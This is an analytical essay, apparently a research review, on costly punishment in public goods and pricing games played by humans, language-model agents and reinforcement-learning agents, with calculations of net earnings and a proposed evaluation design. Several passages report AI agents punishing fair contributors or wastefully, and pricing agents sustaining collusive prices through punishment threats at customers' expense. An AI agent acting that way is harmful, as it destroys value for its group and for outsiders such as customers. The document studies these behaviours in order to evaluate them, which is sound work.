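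Teo treats these findings as provisional because the pattern changes direction between sizes and shifts considerably with the wording. The true amounts of punishment may also have been higher than recorded, because the models replied in ordinary text and the software recorded zero when it couldn't find a number in the reply. Teo expects this to have had little effect on the comparison between high and low contributors.

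The agents may also not have known when they were punished. In Teo's printed examples of the prompts, the message asking an agent whom to punish lists only the current round's contributions, not any punishment the agent has received. The messages asking for a contribution explain the common pool but don't mention that others can punish. If the agents saw nothing else, their only sign of being punished was that they earned less than they should have. They could hardly have retaliated, and the threat of punishment could not have deterred them. The near-zero correlation would then be weak evidence about whether these models would retaliate if they knew they had been punished.

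Bin Tareaf found that the models that spent most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions (a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models), and concluded that groups of agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to humans. The correlation could also arise because agents punished more when contributions were falling, or because some models play erratically and so both punish heavily and cut their contributions. It also includes the two models that neither punished nor changed their contributions. A better test would have the experimenter give agents fixed amounts of punishment and measure their next contributions. Bin Tareaf used this approach in a bargaining game, presenting every model with the same series of offers, and found differences that were not visible in the averages.

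### Groups that can reward as well as punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between communities with and without sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Agents received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could keep or spend on rewards and punishment. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target.

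These payoffs are net of the cost of sanctions. An agent earns 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes or punishes, and 52 if everybody contributes fully and nobody punishes. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so any shortfall from what the contributions should have produced must come from punishment. The last two columns are calculated on that basis.

| Model | Contribution | Net earnings | Earnings from the same contributions without punishment | Loss to punishment |
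|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 2.9 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 2.1 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 48.9 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 | 10.6 |

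(The losses are approximate. For o3-mini at medium reasoning, the published total for all 15 rounds implies earnings of 42.9 per round and a loss of 3.7.)

GPT-4o earned the most because it almost never punished, even though it contributed less than Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini earned 6.7 tokens less than GPT-4o. o3-mini was tested at three reasoning settings, with higher settings letting it work on a problem for longer before answering. With each step up, it contributed more but earned less, because losses to punishment grew faster than the gains from contributions.

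All the models rewarded more often than they punished, the reverse of what people did in the original experiment. The models still had large losses from punishment. Llama used only about 6 tokens on punishment for every 100 on rewards, but punishment wiped out nearly two fifths of what its contributions had added.

Without a control group of agents that could not punish, it is hard to tell whether sanctions were worth these losses. Such a group would have earned at least 40 tokens. In a single run, o3-mini at high reasoning earned less than that, so it did worse than any such control could have. The earnings of o1-mini were also below 40, but too close to it to support the same conclusion. Llama benefited from sanctions only if it would have contributed fewer than 11.4 tokens without them.

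Punishment by AI agents seems unlikely to raise what their groups earn, because Llama contributed about the same when punishment was weaker or more expensive. It gave 18.8 tokens when each punishment token took one from the target, and 18.5 when the punisher paid three tokens to take three. Each figure comes from one run, and rewards were always available, so Llama might still have contributed less with neither rewards nor punishment.

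Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that models that joined the sanctioning group more often generally earned more. This doesn't show that sanctions raised their earnings, since the models may also differ in many other ways. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group at medium reasoning but earned less than it did at low reasoning, when it joined 43% of the time.

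### Contributions near the maximum

The most favourable evidence comes from Avalon-M1-Mini, a model made by the company General Reasoning. Zarov and colleagues trained it to work in teams of up to nine copies of the model. Every agent in a team was trained on the same score, which depended only on the team's result. They then tested versions saved at different stages of training in games that were not used in training.

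In the public goods game without punishment, contributions were 49% of the endowment at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150, then recovered to 51% by step 200. From step 150 onwards, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of games. With a punishment stage, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout training.

Unlike the smaller models, this one responded to punishment much as people in Boston or Nottingham did, at least in its contributions. Zarov and colleagues don't report its net earnings or how much it spent on punishment, so the gain in welfare is unknown. We can calculate how much punishment would have cancelled the gain if we assume their game had the same payoffs as the four-player game at 1:3, though it may not have. The table uses 95.5%, the middle of the range, as the contribution with punishment.

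| Training step | Contribution without punishment | Increase with punishment, share of endowment | Points per person per round that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49% | 46.5 points | 1.4 |
| 100 | 81% | 14.5 points | 0.4 |
| 150 | 31% | 64.5 points | 1.9 |
| 200 | 51% | 44.5 points | 1.3 |

Nikiforakis and Normann's players each bought about 0.84 punishment points per round at this ratio. That much punishment would have left Avalon-M1-Mini's groups better off at every stage except step 100, but the 2.5 points that Bin Tareaf recorded would have left them worse off at every stage.

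Low spending on punishment seems more likely, because agents that contribute about 95% give each other few reasons to punish. But this assumes that they punished only free-riders. In another of the games, agents could spend tokens against a rival team, and they spent 56% of their tokens on this at training step 50. That share fell to about 2% around step 150 and later rose to between 10% and 12%. A model that spends this much on harming rivals at one stage of its training might also spend heavily on punishment.

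Zarov's team also ran a fishing game in which agents could report one another to an authority. No agent ever did, and the fish stock never collapsed. The team did not run the game without an authority, so the results can't show whether the threat of being reported had any effect. The public goods results include a comparison with and without punishment, so they are better evidence that punishment changed the agents' behavior.

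### Would stronger models do better?

None of the five studies tested the leading models of late 2026. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their games between January and March 2025, with models that companies have since replaced several times. Bin Tareaf chose models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and warns that the results don't show how frontier models behave. The only reasoning model among them completed too few public goods games to be included. Zarov and colleagues say their model is also well below the frontier.

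Stronger models may have more to gain from punishment because some of them contribute less without it. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso where more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end, which the Qwen models didn't do. In the games run by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6 tokens, while the others contributed at least 13.7. However, members of groups that contribute less also have more occasions to punish, which can lead to large losses, as it did for o3-mini.

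Model size is no better as a guide. Among the Qwen3 models that Bin Tareaf tested, last-round contributions without punishment fell from 100% of the endowment at 4 and 8 billion parameters to 50% at 14 billion and zero at 32 billion. In the older Qwen2.5 family, they rose from 48% at 7 billion to 79% at 14 billion. Because the trend differs even between one company's model families, researchers have to measure directly the net effect of punishment among today's strongest models.

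### Agents that learn to punish

Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually repeats those that bring more reward. Their agents started with no knowledge of the games, so they could not have learned about punishment from text about people.

Each agent first learns to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most, and treats those actions as defection. It then punishes defection in proportion to the harm. At first it always punishes, but it does so less often if the other agent keeps defecting, which is meant to avoid losses from punishment that doesn't work. The punisher loses as much as the target does.

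In a public goods game that Tang and colleagues ran with five agents, each could contribute one unit, which was multiplied by three and shared equally. Contributing left an agent 0.4 units worse off but added 2 to the group's total. A fine of just over 0.1 from each of the other four agents was therefore enough to make contributing worthwhile. The researchers set the fine at 0.7, and the agents learned to cooperate.

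If all four punished one free-rider at full strength, they destroyed 5.6 units. The free-rider would have to make three extra contributions to make up the loss. Agents that have learned to cooperate might recover it quickly, but they go through a good deal of punishment before they learn. A fair account of net earnings would include this training period, much as it includes the costly early rounds in human experiments.

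The researchers also compared their method with several others in four more complex games. In one, any agent could give up 4 points to clear a pile of snow, which gave all four agents 6 points each. In another, agents earned more by hunting a stag together than by each hunting a hare. Their method led to high group returns in all four games. The agents learned from their own rewards, which included the points they gave up to punish others and the points they lost when punished, but the published group returns leave out both. Every method in the comparison also allowed agents to punish, so there was no matched control without punishment.

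One of the rival methods made matters worse by giving agents an artificial bonus for punishing behaviour that the group disapproved of. In a coin-collecting game, its agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. Because of the bonus, agents gained from punishing even though the punishment produced nothing for the group.

Leaving out the cost of punishment also makes it hard to judge the method's main feature, which is that agents adjust their punishment to the results. When Tang and colleagues made their agents always punish defection instead, group returns hardly changed, falling from 439.3 to 438.8 in the largest game. They explain that agents trained together soon stopped defecting, so there was little to punish under either rule. But against an opponent that always defected, the adaptive agents punished less and less while the others kept punishing. Only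 a measure that subtracts the cost of punishment would show how much the adaptive agents saved.

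## Should an AI agent's punishment be judged by its effects or by its targets?

A developer who lets an AI agent punish others could judge the punishment in two ways. Under the target test, punishment is acceptable if it falls on free-riders. Under the effect test, it is acceptable if the group's net earnings exceed those of a matched control group.

The two tests often give the same result. Students in Muscat often punished contributors and ended up far poorer, so they failed both tests. So did the language models that punished high contributors in Teo's experiment. But punishment can be well aimed and leave a group worse off, as it did in Fehr and Gächter's groups with changing members, where players mostly punished low contributors. Punishment can also hit some contributors without lowering the group's earnings. When Ambrus and Greiner combined false records with harsh punishment, some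 of the punishment fell on contributors, yet average earnings were slightly, though not significantly, higher than in the control.

### One rule at three multipliers

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested the same punishment rule in games where contributing helped the group and in games where it did harm. Six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played a public goods game of 40 rounds. Each agent received 10 tokens per round and could spend up to three on punishment, and each token spent took three from the target. After every ten rounds, a software component called the Overseer removed the agent with the least wealth, leaving two agents at the end.

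The control groups had no rules beyond those of the game. In the deliberating groups, agents could propose rules every ten rounds and adopt them by majority vote. A third set of groups received rules that a search program had found beforehand. In that search, a language model wrote sets of rules, the program ran a game under each, and the model revised those that scored well. Under the winning rules, agents were supposed to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they would, and spend one token punishing anyone who had contributed less, up to one token per round.

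The program had searched for these "evolved" rules in a game that multiplied the pool by 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then imposed them unchanged in games with multipliers of 1 and 0.75. At 0.75, ten tokens in the pool return only 7.5 to the group, so the group does best if nobody contributes.

They compared the groups by a stability score,

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C.$$

*P* is the agents' average wealth as a share of what full contribution by everyone would have produced, *V* is the share of agents still in the game at the end, and *C* is the share of all tokens that agents spent on punishment. The score comes from *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*. Kumar and colleagues (2026) chose its weights to put productivity first while still rewarding survival and discouraging aggression.

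Net earnings, which differ from this score, can be calculated from the published values of *S* and *P*. The table gives averages over ten games, in tokens per round for each agent still playing. An agent earns 10 if nobody contributes or punishes.

| Multiplier | Rules | Stability score | Change in earnings from contributions | Loss to punishment | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 0.332 | +0.7 | 1.2 | 9.5 |
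| 1.5 | Deliberated | 0.380 | +1.7 | 0.4 | 11.3 |
| 1.5 | Evolved | 0.470 | +4.9 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| 1 | None | 0.422 | 0 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| 1 | Deliberated | 0.465 | 0 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| 1 | Evolved | 0.475 | 0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.513 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.75 | Deliberated | 0.536 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| 0.75 | Evolved | 0.477 | −2.5 | 0.0 | 7.5 |

(Some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

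The evolved rules punish only agents who held something back, so they pass the target test at every multiplier. Judged by their effect on earnings, they are excellent at a multiplier of 1.5, where they came first, and harmful at 0.75, where they came last.

Much of this change does not appear in the stability score. Under the evolved rules, net earnings fell by half from the highest multiplier to the lowest, while the score rose slightly. This happened because *P* compares a group with full contribution at the same multiplier, even where full contribution is wasteful. The survival term does not affect the comparison, because the Overseer always removed four agents, which gave every group the same 0.1 points.

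The evolved rules threaten enough punishment to enforce either kind of contribution. If five agents follow the rules and the sixth keeps all 10 tokens, the free-rider gains 7.5 tokens at a multiplier of 1.5 and loses 15 to punishment. At a multiplier of 0.75, it gains 8.75 and still loses 15.

However, agents under the evolved rules almost never punished, and they may have contributed only because the rules told them to. To test this, an experimenter would have to delete only the punishment rule. Niranjani and colleagues also never ran a control in which punishment was impossible.

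The paper reports that no agent spent anything on punishment in any of these games, but its own figures imply otherwise. At a multiplier of 1, contributions can't change a group's total wealth, so every group that never punished should have earned 10 tokens per agent, but the control groups earned 8.7. Their stability scores are also lower than the formula gives for groups that never punish, by exactly the amount this shortfall predicts. Agents may have punished because of the Overseer, since spending one token to take three from a rival makes an agent less likely to be the poorest.

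Niranjani and colleagues ran 30 games with deliberation in which agents wrote their own rules. Ten were public goods games, and the rest were in two other settings. In 29 games, the agents adopted penalties for an authority to apply, such as automatic deductions for contributing too little, but they never told members to pay to punish one another. The software did not apply these penalties, so agents just read them and decided whether to comply. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to make rules that punish its own members. Another possible reason is that the deliberating agents had to vote without any debate and without seeing the scoring formula, which the search program's prompt spelled out. The losses in the control groups suggest that this model is quite willing to punish, whatever rules it writes.

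### People enforce harmful contributions too

In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) had students in Melbourne play a similar game for 20 rounds. In one version, each token contributed paid 0.2 tokens to each of the four group members, so the group got back only 0.8. Players contributed 3.4 tokens per round when they could punish at a 1:3 ratio (each token spent removed three from the target) and 0.7 when they could not punish. Across this version and another in which contributions did not change the group's total, below-average contributors received more than three times as much punishment as above-average ones.

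Abbink and colleagues report that players who could punish earned 10.8 tokens less over the whole game than players who could not. The extra contributions alone would have cost exactly that much, so the figure appears to leave out the losses from punishment. Groups used an average of 39 units of punishment in the first 19 rounds. If these units were punishment points, they destroyed another 39 tokens per person.

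A second experiment suggests why this happened. Abbink and colleagues showed new participants the instructions for the harmful game and paid them for guessing how most others would rate each contribution. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. So players who punished low contributors were enforcing a norm that many people shared, even though it made everyone poorer.

### The case for judging effects

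The idea that punishment needs to earn its keep is much older than these experiments. Econlib's *Cases Unmeet for Punishment* reproduces a chapter in which the philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued, in 1789, that punishment is itself an evil and is justified only if it prevents a greater one. Bentham listed four kinds of punishment that fail this condition, and a punishment aimed at a free-rider can be any of them:

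- It is groundless if the act did no harm on the whole, like keeping one's tokens at a multiplier of 0.75.
- It is ineffective if it can't change behaviour. One of Bentham's examples is a law that nobody has told the offender about, which is close to the position of an AI agent whose prompt never mentions punishment.
- It is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents, as in many ten-round experiments.
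- It is needless if something cheaper would work. Bentham suggested instruction, and the groups at Brown University that talked face to face contributed nearly everything without punishment.

The economist Gary Becker turned the same reasoning into a calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, defines the social loss from crime as

$$L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b\,p f O.$$

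*O* is the number of offences, and *D* is the harm they do minus what offenders gain. *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, *p* is the probability of conviction, and *f* is the loss the punishment imposes on a convicted offender. The factor *b* converts that loss into a loss to society. For a fine, *b* is about zero, because somebody else receives the money. For prison, it is above 1, because other people pay for it.

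The best policy minimizes *L*, and it usually leaves some offences unpunished. Becker points out that a government would try to convict almost every offender if it ignored the cost of enforcement and cared only about deterrence, or only about making the punishment fit the crime. If it cared only about deterrence, it would also make punishment very severe.

The accounting rule for punishment games works the same way. In the four-player game, each token withheld reduces the group's total earnings by 0.6 tokens, so *D* is 0.6. Everyone can see what the others contributed, so *C* is zero. At a 1:3 ratio, a punisher spends 1 token to take 3 from a target, so the group loses 4 tokens for every 3 taken and *b* is 4/3. If contributing destroys value, *D* is negative and the loss is smallest when nobody punishes.

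The effect test makes sense only for an agent's whole policy over a whole game, including any cooperation the policy brings about without punishment. Abbink and colleagues note that punishment is always wasteful in the short term, so an agent that punished only when the immediate benefits outweighed the losses would never punish, and others would soon learn to ignore its threats.

### The case for judging targets

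A developer can control an agent but not the group it joins. The same punishment can lower earnings over ten rounds and raise them over fifty, and its effect also depends on the other members. Partners also affected the outcome of pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where a patient language-model seller paired with a short-sighted one settled at a price of $1.65, well below the collusive benchmark of $1.80. An agent's choice of targets seems to depend more on the agent itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise suggests giving AI agents cooperative dispositions, which they could carry from one group to another.

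But an agent's targets also depend on its partners. An agent among full contributors has no free-riders to punish, while an agent among free-riders can punish almost no one else. Testing an agent with many kinds of partners solves this problem, whether the agent is judged by its effects or by its targets.

A threat that works may never be carried out, so an evaluator would have no costs to count and no targets to inspect. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found a way to expose such threats in simulated markets. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices, one against a rival that copied its last price and another against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each model played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit.

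Tran and Yu then copied each running market and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period. In the first pair, the other seller ignored the cut, so cutting paid. In the second, the other seller matched it in full, so cutting lost money. The two pairs had looked identical, but only the second contained a working threat. (Only four of the nine agents trained against the undercutting rival enforced high prices in this way.)

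In a public goods game, an experimenter could force one agent to keep its tokens for a round and watch how the others respond. The experimenter should also force an unusually high contribution, because an agent that punished every departure from the usual contribution would appear to enforce cooperation if tested only with low ones. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which pricing algorithms started price wars whether a rival had raised or cut its price.

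Effects are also harder to measure than targets. Every punishment has a visible target, but one feud can change a whole group's earnings, so estimates of punishment's effects are noisy. In Melbourne, with ten groups in each condition, the estimated effect of punishment with retaliation in the last five rounds had a standard error of 2.2 tokens. Reducing that to 0.5 would take about 190 groups per condition. Running that many groups is a serious obstacle with human players, but much less of one with AI agents.

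Tran and Yu also reduced the noise by giving both copies of a market the same random numbers. With models they ran themselves, the two copies gave the same answers in 94–98% of calls when nothing had been changed. With models they could reach only through OpenAI's interface, the figure was 23–45%, so evaluating such models would take many more games.

The last argument for the target test is about whether the punished player deserved it, and more data can't rebut that argument. Suppose an agent spends 3 tokens punishing a full contributor in the first round of a ten-round game, only to show what it can do. The other two players are frightened, and each contributes 2 extra tokens in each of the nine remaining rounds. In the four-player game, the punishment destroys 12 tokens and the extra contributions add 21.6. The group is better off, but many people would still say that the agent had wronged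 the player it punished.

Bentham counted the satisfaction that people get from seeing an offender punished, but held that it could never equal the pain. The experiments can't confirm that. A player who spends a token on punishment in the last round presumably finds it worth at least one token, but if that token takes three from the target, the satisfaction would have to be worth four to make up for the loss. In any case, people who object to undeserved punishment are not making a claim about satisfaction.

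A better reply is to use the target test as a limit on the effect test. A developer could forbid an agent from punishing anyone it believes has contributed fairly, however much the group might gain, and also require evidence that its remaining punishment does some good. A free-rider's fault would then make punishment permissible but would not be enough reason to punish. These two requirements would rule out both the show of force and the evolved rules at 0.75.

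### People outside the group

Punishment may benefit a group while harming people outside it. Sellers who keep prices high, for example, are cooperating, and a seller who cuts prices is free-riding on their restraint. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains, a firm may pass up a profitable price cut because it fears starting a price war.

Suppose two sellers earn 6 each when they compete and 10 each when they both keep prices high, and that the high prices cost their customers 11 in total. A threat of punishment that keeps prices high makes the sellers 8 better off and everyone together 3 worse off. The threat passes the effect test if only the sellers count. It also passes the target test, because only a seller who lets the other down by cutting prices would be punished. Becker applied the social-loss calculation to this case, with firms choosing how closely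 to watch for price-cutters and how hard to punish them. The calculation is the same as for crime, except that it minimises the loss to the colluding firms instead of to society.

The effect test can meet this objection by counting everyone the punishment affects. This is fairly easy in a simulated market, where the experimenter knows what customers pay and what the goods are worth to them. Elsewhere, somebody has to decide who counts and put a value on their losses. The target test can't be fixed in a similar way, because it relies on the group's own idea of a free-rider.

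It isn't clear that a group of AI agents' earnings are good for anyone. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) warns that nobody knows what models want and researchers should not assume human incentives apply to them. Tokens in a game may be worth nothing to the model that wins them. In real use, the earnings that matter are mostly those of the people and companies the agents work for, and of anyone else their actions affect.

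### Measuring one agent's punishment

Several evaluations already do part of what an effect test needs. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) separates the rules of a situation from the other agents in it, so researchers can test one agent in many combinations of the two. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test to run before a model is released. The test mixes cooperative and selfish strategies in different proportions, in groups of 4 to 256, plays each mixture 200 times, and scores the group's total reward on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest. Neither design isolates punishment. Alsobay and colleagues did isolate it, but their players were human and they compared whole groups, not individual agents.

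The design below combines these methods with Tran and Yu's forced deviations. It is a suggestion and does not come from any of these papers.

An evaluator would put the agent into groups with different partners, such as steady contributors, free-riders, players who match what others give, and players who retaliate. Each group would play three versions of the same game. Everyone can punish in the first, everyone except the tested agent can in the second, and nobody can in the third. All the players would know which version they were playing. Comparing the first two versions shows what the agent's punishment adds, and comparing the first with the third shows whether the group should have punishment.

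In the first comparison, players can punish in both versions, so *p* in the accounting rule becomes the difference in average punishment points between them. This difference covers the whole group, so any retaliation the agent provokes counts against it, and any punishment that others no longer need to carry out counts in its favor.

The evaluator would repeat this with short and long games, with accurate and faulty records, and with multipliers that make contributing valuable, neutral or harmful. These invented figures show what the results might look like for an agent in the four-player game at 1:3, in tokens per person per round.

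| Setting | Share of punishment that hit real free-riders | Change from contributions | Loss to punishment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 95% | +0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| 50 rounds | 95% | +1.8 | 0.4 | +1.4 |
| 50 rounds, 10% false records | 70% | +1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| 50 rounds, contributing destroys value | 95% | −0.6 | 0.4 | −1.0 |

A single score would combine these columns and hide the reasons for the result, as the stability score did. With separate columns, a developer could see that this agent chooses its targets well, that it should not punish in short games or where records are unreliable, and that it can't tell when contributing is harmful. The evaluator should also record what the agent could see, because punishing a contributor with a false record is a different mistake from punishing one the agent knows to be honest.

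Forced deviations would reveal threats that the agent never needed to carry out. The evaluator could check the method on simple programs with known behaviour, such as programs that always punish free-riders, punish at random or never punish. Tran and Yu used known punishers in the same way.

Testing every combination would take about 65,000 hours of computing if each game took about two hours, as Niranjani and colleagues' games did. Three game lengths, three error rates, three multipliers and four kinds of partner make 108 settings, and playing all three versions 100 times in each would take 32,400 games. Alsobay and colleagues' approach is more practical. An evaluator could spread 150 settings across the possible combinations and play each version once in each setting, which would take about 900 hours in all, then repeat a few settings many times to check the pattern.

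Simulated partners may still behave differently from the agents and people that the tested agent later meets. Tran and Yu note that if a deployed agent can't be copied, evaluators would have to test it in a replica of its market or compare similar markets, and both methods give less precise results.
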